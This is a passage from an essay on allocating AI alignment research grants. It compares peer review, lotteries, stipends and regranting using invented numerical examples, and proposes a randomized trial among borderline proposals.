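Avin totals each simulation's results after 50 simulated years, but many alignment funders expect the most important decisions about AI to come much sooner. EA Funds cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on how large the field can become. Exploring sacrifices something now for later gains, so a short horizon seems to favour projects that reviewers already know are good.

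However, the number of funding rounds matters more than the number of years. In the earlier invented example comparing Avin's rules, *triage*, which splits the grants between reviewers and a lottery, fell 1.33 points behind peer review in the first round and regained 1 point in the second. If it gained another point in the third, it would be ahead overall. The next table shows how long it would take to complete three rounds, and the ten rounds that fit into Avin's 50 years.

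| Wait for a decision | Length of project | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Avin's model) | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 7 months | 1 year | 4.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 week | 3 months | 0.8 years | 2.7 years |

The seven-month wait is typical of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months. At that pace, a funder who expects to have five years still has time for some exploration, but one who expects 18 months probably doesn't, unless the projects are very short. A funder learns less from short projects, though. Three months may be enough to test a monitoring tool, but it is rarely enough to tell whether a new theory of AI behaviour is worth pursuing.

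### Projects that do harm

The worst project in Avin's landscape is worth zero, so a bad grant wastes time and money but does no damage. Alignment research can do damage, for example by helping developers build more capable systems or by publishing a dangerous technique. A forum user, defun (2024), objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* to Open Philanthropy's funding of tests for AI agents. One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620, and defun complained that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were themselves building agents. Such tests can also warn people about dangerous abilities, so it is hard to say whether a grant like this does more harm than good.

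Daniel listed changes to make to Avin's model before applying it to effective altruism, including adding harmful projects and discoveries that turn an apparently good project into a bad one. Daniel began to program some of the changes but ran only preliminary experiments.

An invented example shows why harm matters so much for a lottery. A funder receives 100 applications, of which ten are worth +10 each, 80 are worth nothing and ten are worth −15 each. The total is 100 − 150, or −50, so a pure lottery averages −0.5 per grant, which is worse than funding nothing.

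Now suppose staff remove eight of the harmful projects before the draw. The other 92 are together worth 100 − 30, or 70, which is about 0.76 per grant. With 20 grants, the expected total rises from −10 to about +15, although the staff have not tried to identify the good projects. The table shows what happens when the screen is worse.

| Projects removed before the draw | Good projects left | Harmful projects left | Average per grant |
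|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | −0.50 |
| 3 harmful | 10 | 7 | −0.05 |
| 4 harmful | 10 | 6 | +0.10 |
| 8 harmful | 10 | 2 | +0.76 |
| 8 harmful and 5 good | 5 | 2 | +0.23 |
| 8 harmful and 7 good | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The screen only has to catch four of the ten harmful projects to make the draw worthwhile. But most of the benefit can disappear if staff mistake unfamiliar projects for dangerous ones, as the last two rows show. The result also depends heavily on how harmful the worst project is. With a screen that catches eight of the ten, the average would fall from +0.76 to −0.16 if one of the two missed projects were worth −100.

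A basic screen need not take long. *Request for comments EA projects evaluation platform*, an older proposal for assessing projects in the effective altruism community, allowed about 15 minutes per project to look for dangerous information and obviously unsuitable ideas, or 25 hours for 100 applications. Two referees would then spend two to five hours each on a project, one assessing its benefits and the other its possible harms. A lottery funder could save time by using the second stage only for projects that worried someone in the first.

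### Four ways to fund independent researchers

For independent researchers, how long a grant lasts may matter as much as who gets it. Suppose a fund has $3 million a year to give, roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025, and 150 competent applicants who each need $60,000 for a year's work.

A yearly draw would give 50 people a full year's funding. It is quick to run, and someone with no connections has the same chance as someone who knows the staff. But each applicant has only a one-in-three chance each year. If people have to take another job the first time they lose, they will get half a year of funding on average before they leave. A one-off draw can pay for a short test of an idea, but it is a poor way to support research that takes years.

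If the fund gave everyone a steady stipend instead, each would get $20,000 a year. Sakamoto's results favour this in a closed field, because people stay long enough to get through unproductive periods. But $20,000 is too little for many people to live on. The stipend would also shrink as more people qualified, and anyone can claim to be an independent researcher. With 1,500 eligible people, each would get $2,000.

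Stipends also commit the funder for years, and much of the money comes from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of safety funding to AI companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If the two-year risk stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of a crash within five years would be about 23 per cent. A funder could protect its researchers by setting aside the full cost of each stipend at the start.

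Regranting can get money to someone within days, and a single regrantor can fund an idea that puzzles everyone else. For its 2025 programme, Manifund raised $2.25 million and gave each regrantor at least $100,000. One of the larger grants it lists is $85,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, which a panel of technical reviewers might well have rejected.

On the other hand, regrantors can support only people they hear about, and Wang's study of rejected papers gives some reason to doubt that one person's enthusiasm predicts success. Regranting also makes it easier for a harmful project to get money, because it needs only one supporter. If ten regrantors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will want to fund it. A short period for objections before payment would reduce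 this risk but slow down grants.

The fund could instead reserve some money for agendas its reviewers can't judge, and choose among them by lottery. This is the closest option to *triage*, and it could help the kind of applicant Astral Codex Ten had to turn away. With 10 per cent of the budget, the fund could support five such projects a year. If one in ten such projects is valuable, the fund would have a 41 per cent chance of supporting at least one valuable project in the first year and a 79 per cent chance within three years.

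But reviewers who can't tell whether a project is promising may also be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. If they caught only two of the ten harmful projects in the earlier example, the draw would average −0.2 per grant. Limiting the reserve to work unlikely to do much damage even if it goes badly, such as mathematical theory, would be safer, although it would exclude some unfamiliar ideas. Applicants might also make ordinary projects look strange to qualify for the reserved money.

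The fund could combine these options. With the same $3 million, it could support 50 people on three-year stipends of $60,000 a year and admit about 17 new people each year. It could draw lots for those places when it couldn't tell which of the good applicants were better, and let regrantors pay for a few months of work by people not yet ready to apply. The models suggest that this would work better than repeated one-year draws if most newcomers start close to existing work, but nobody has simulated or tried this combination in alignment.

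### A trial near the funding line

A funder could test its own judgment with little downside by drawing lots only among proposals it finds hard to separate. Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives disguised examples of such borderline cases, which the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. AI may be creating more of them. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines a funding competition in which about 5 per cent of proposals now score below the quality threshold of 70 per cent, down from about 20 per cent in earlier years.

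Suppose a fund receives 400 applications a year. A trial could work like this:

1. Staff reject any project that seems likely to do harm.
2. Two reviewers independently score the rest and record whether they feel able to judge each one.
3. The fund supports the clearly strong proposals and rejects the clearly weak ones.
4. It draws lots among the 80 closest to the funding line and supports 40 of them.
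5. After 18 months, assessors with different views about alignment judge what both the winners and the losers have produced, without knowing the scores or who won.

Comparing lottery winners with losers would show what the grants achieved, as in New Zealand's trial. Funders could also compare the winners' original review scores with their results to see whether reviewers could tell good borderline proposals from bad ones. This would be a fairer test than most studies of peer review, because chance would have decided which of these proposals got money.

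The fund would lose little by running the trial. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the value of borderline projects, the top half by score would be about 0.16 standard deviations better on average than a random half. The fund would give up only that difference on these 40 grants, and nothing if the scores contain no information.

A small fund would have to run a trial for several years to detect moderate effects. By the standard used earlier for trials, it could reliably detect a difference between winners and losers only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations after one year, or about 0.4 after three. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and results would take about 113 funded projects, or nearly three years of draws. If a third of the losers found equivalent funding elsewhere, comparing all the losers with the winners would require 2.25 times as many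 people. The fund would therefore have to track applicants' other grants, and several funders might do better to run the trial together.

After 18 months, the assessors could judge whether the work was sound, whether other researchers had used it and whether the person was still in the field. They could not know whether a theory would eventually help to control a very capable system. Using assessors who disagree about alignment would also show how much the results depend on whose standards the fund applies.

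Proposals that neither reviewer felt able to judge should enter a separate draw, subject to the same screen for harm. There would probably be too few to compare average results, but the fund could measure something closer to Avin's idea of exploration. Reviewers could predict the results of other unpublished work in the same areas, once before the draw and again after the funded projects ended. If their predictions improved more in the areas that won grants than in those that lost, the lottery would have extended the range of research the fund could judge.
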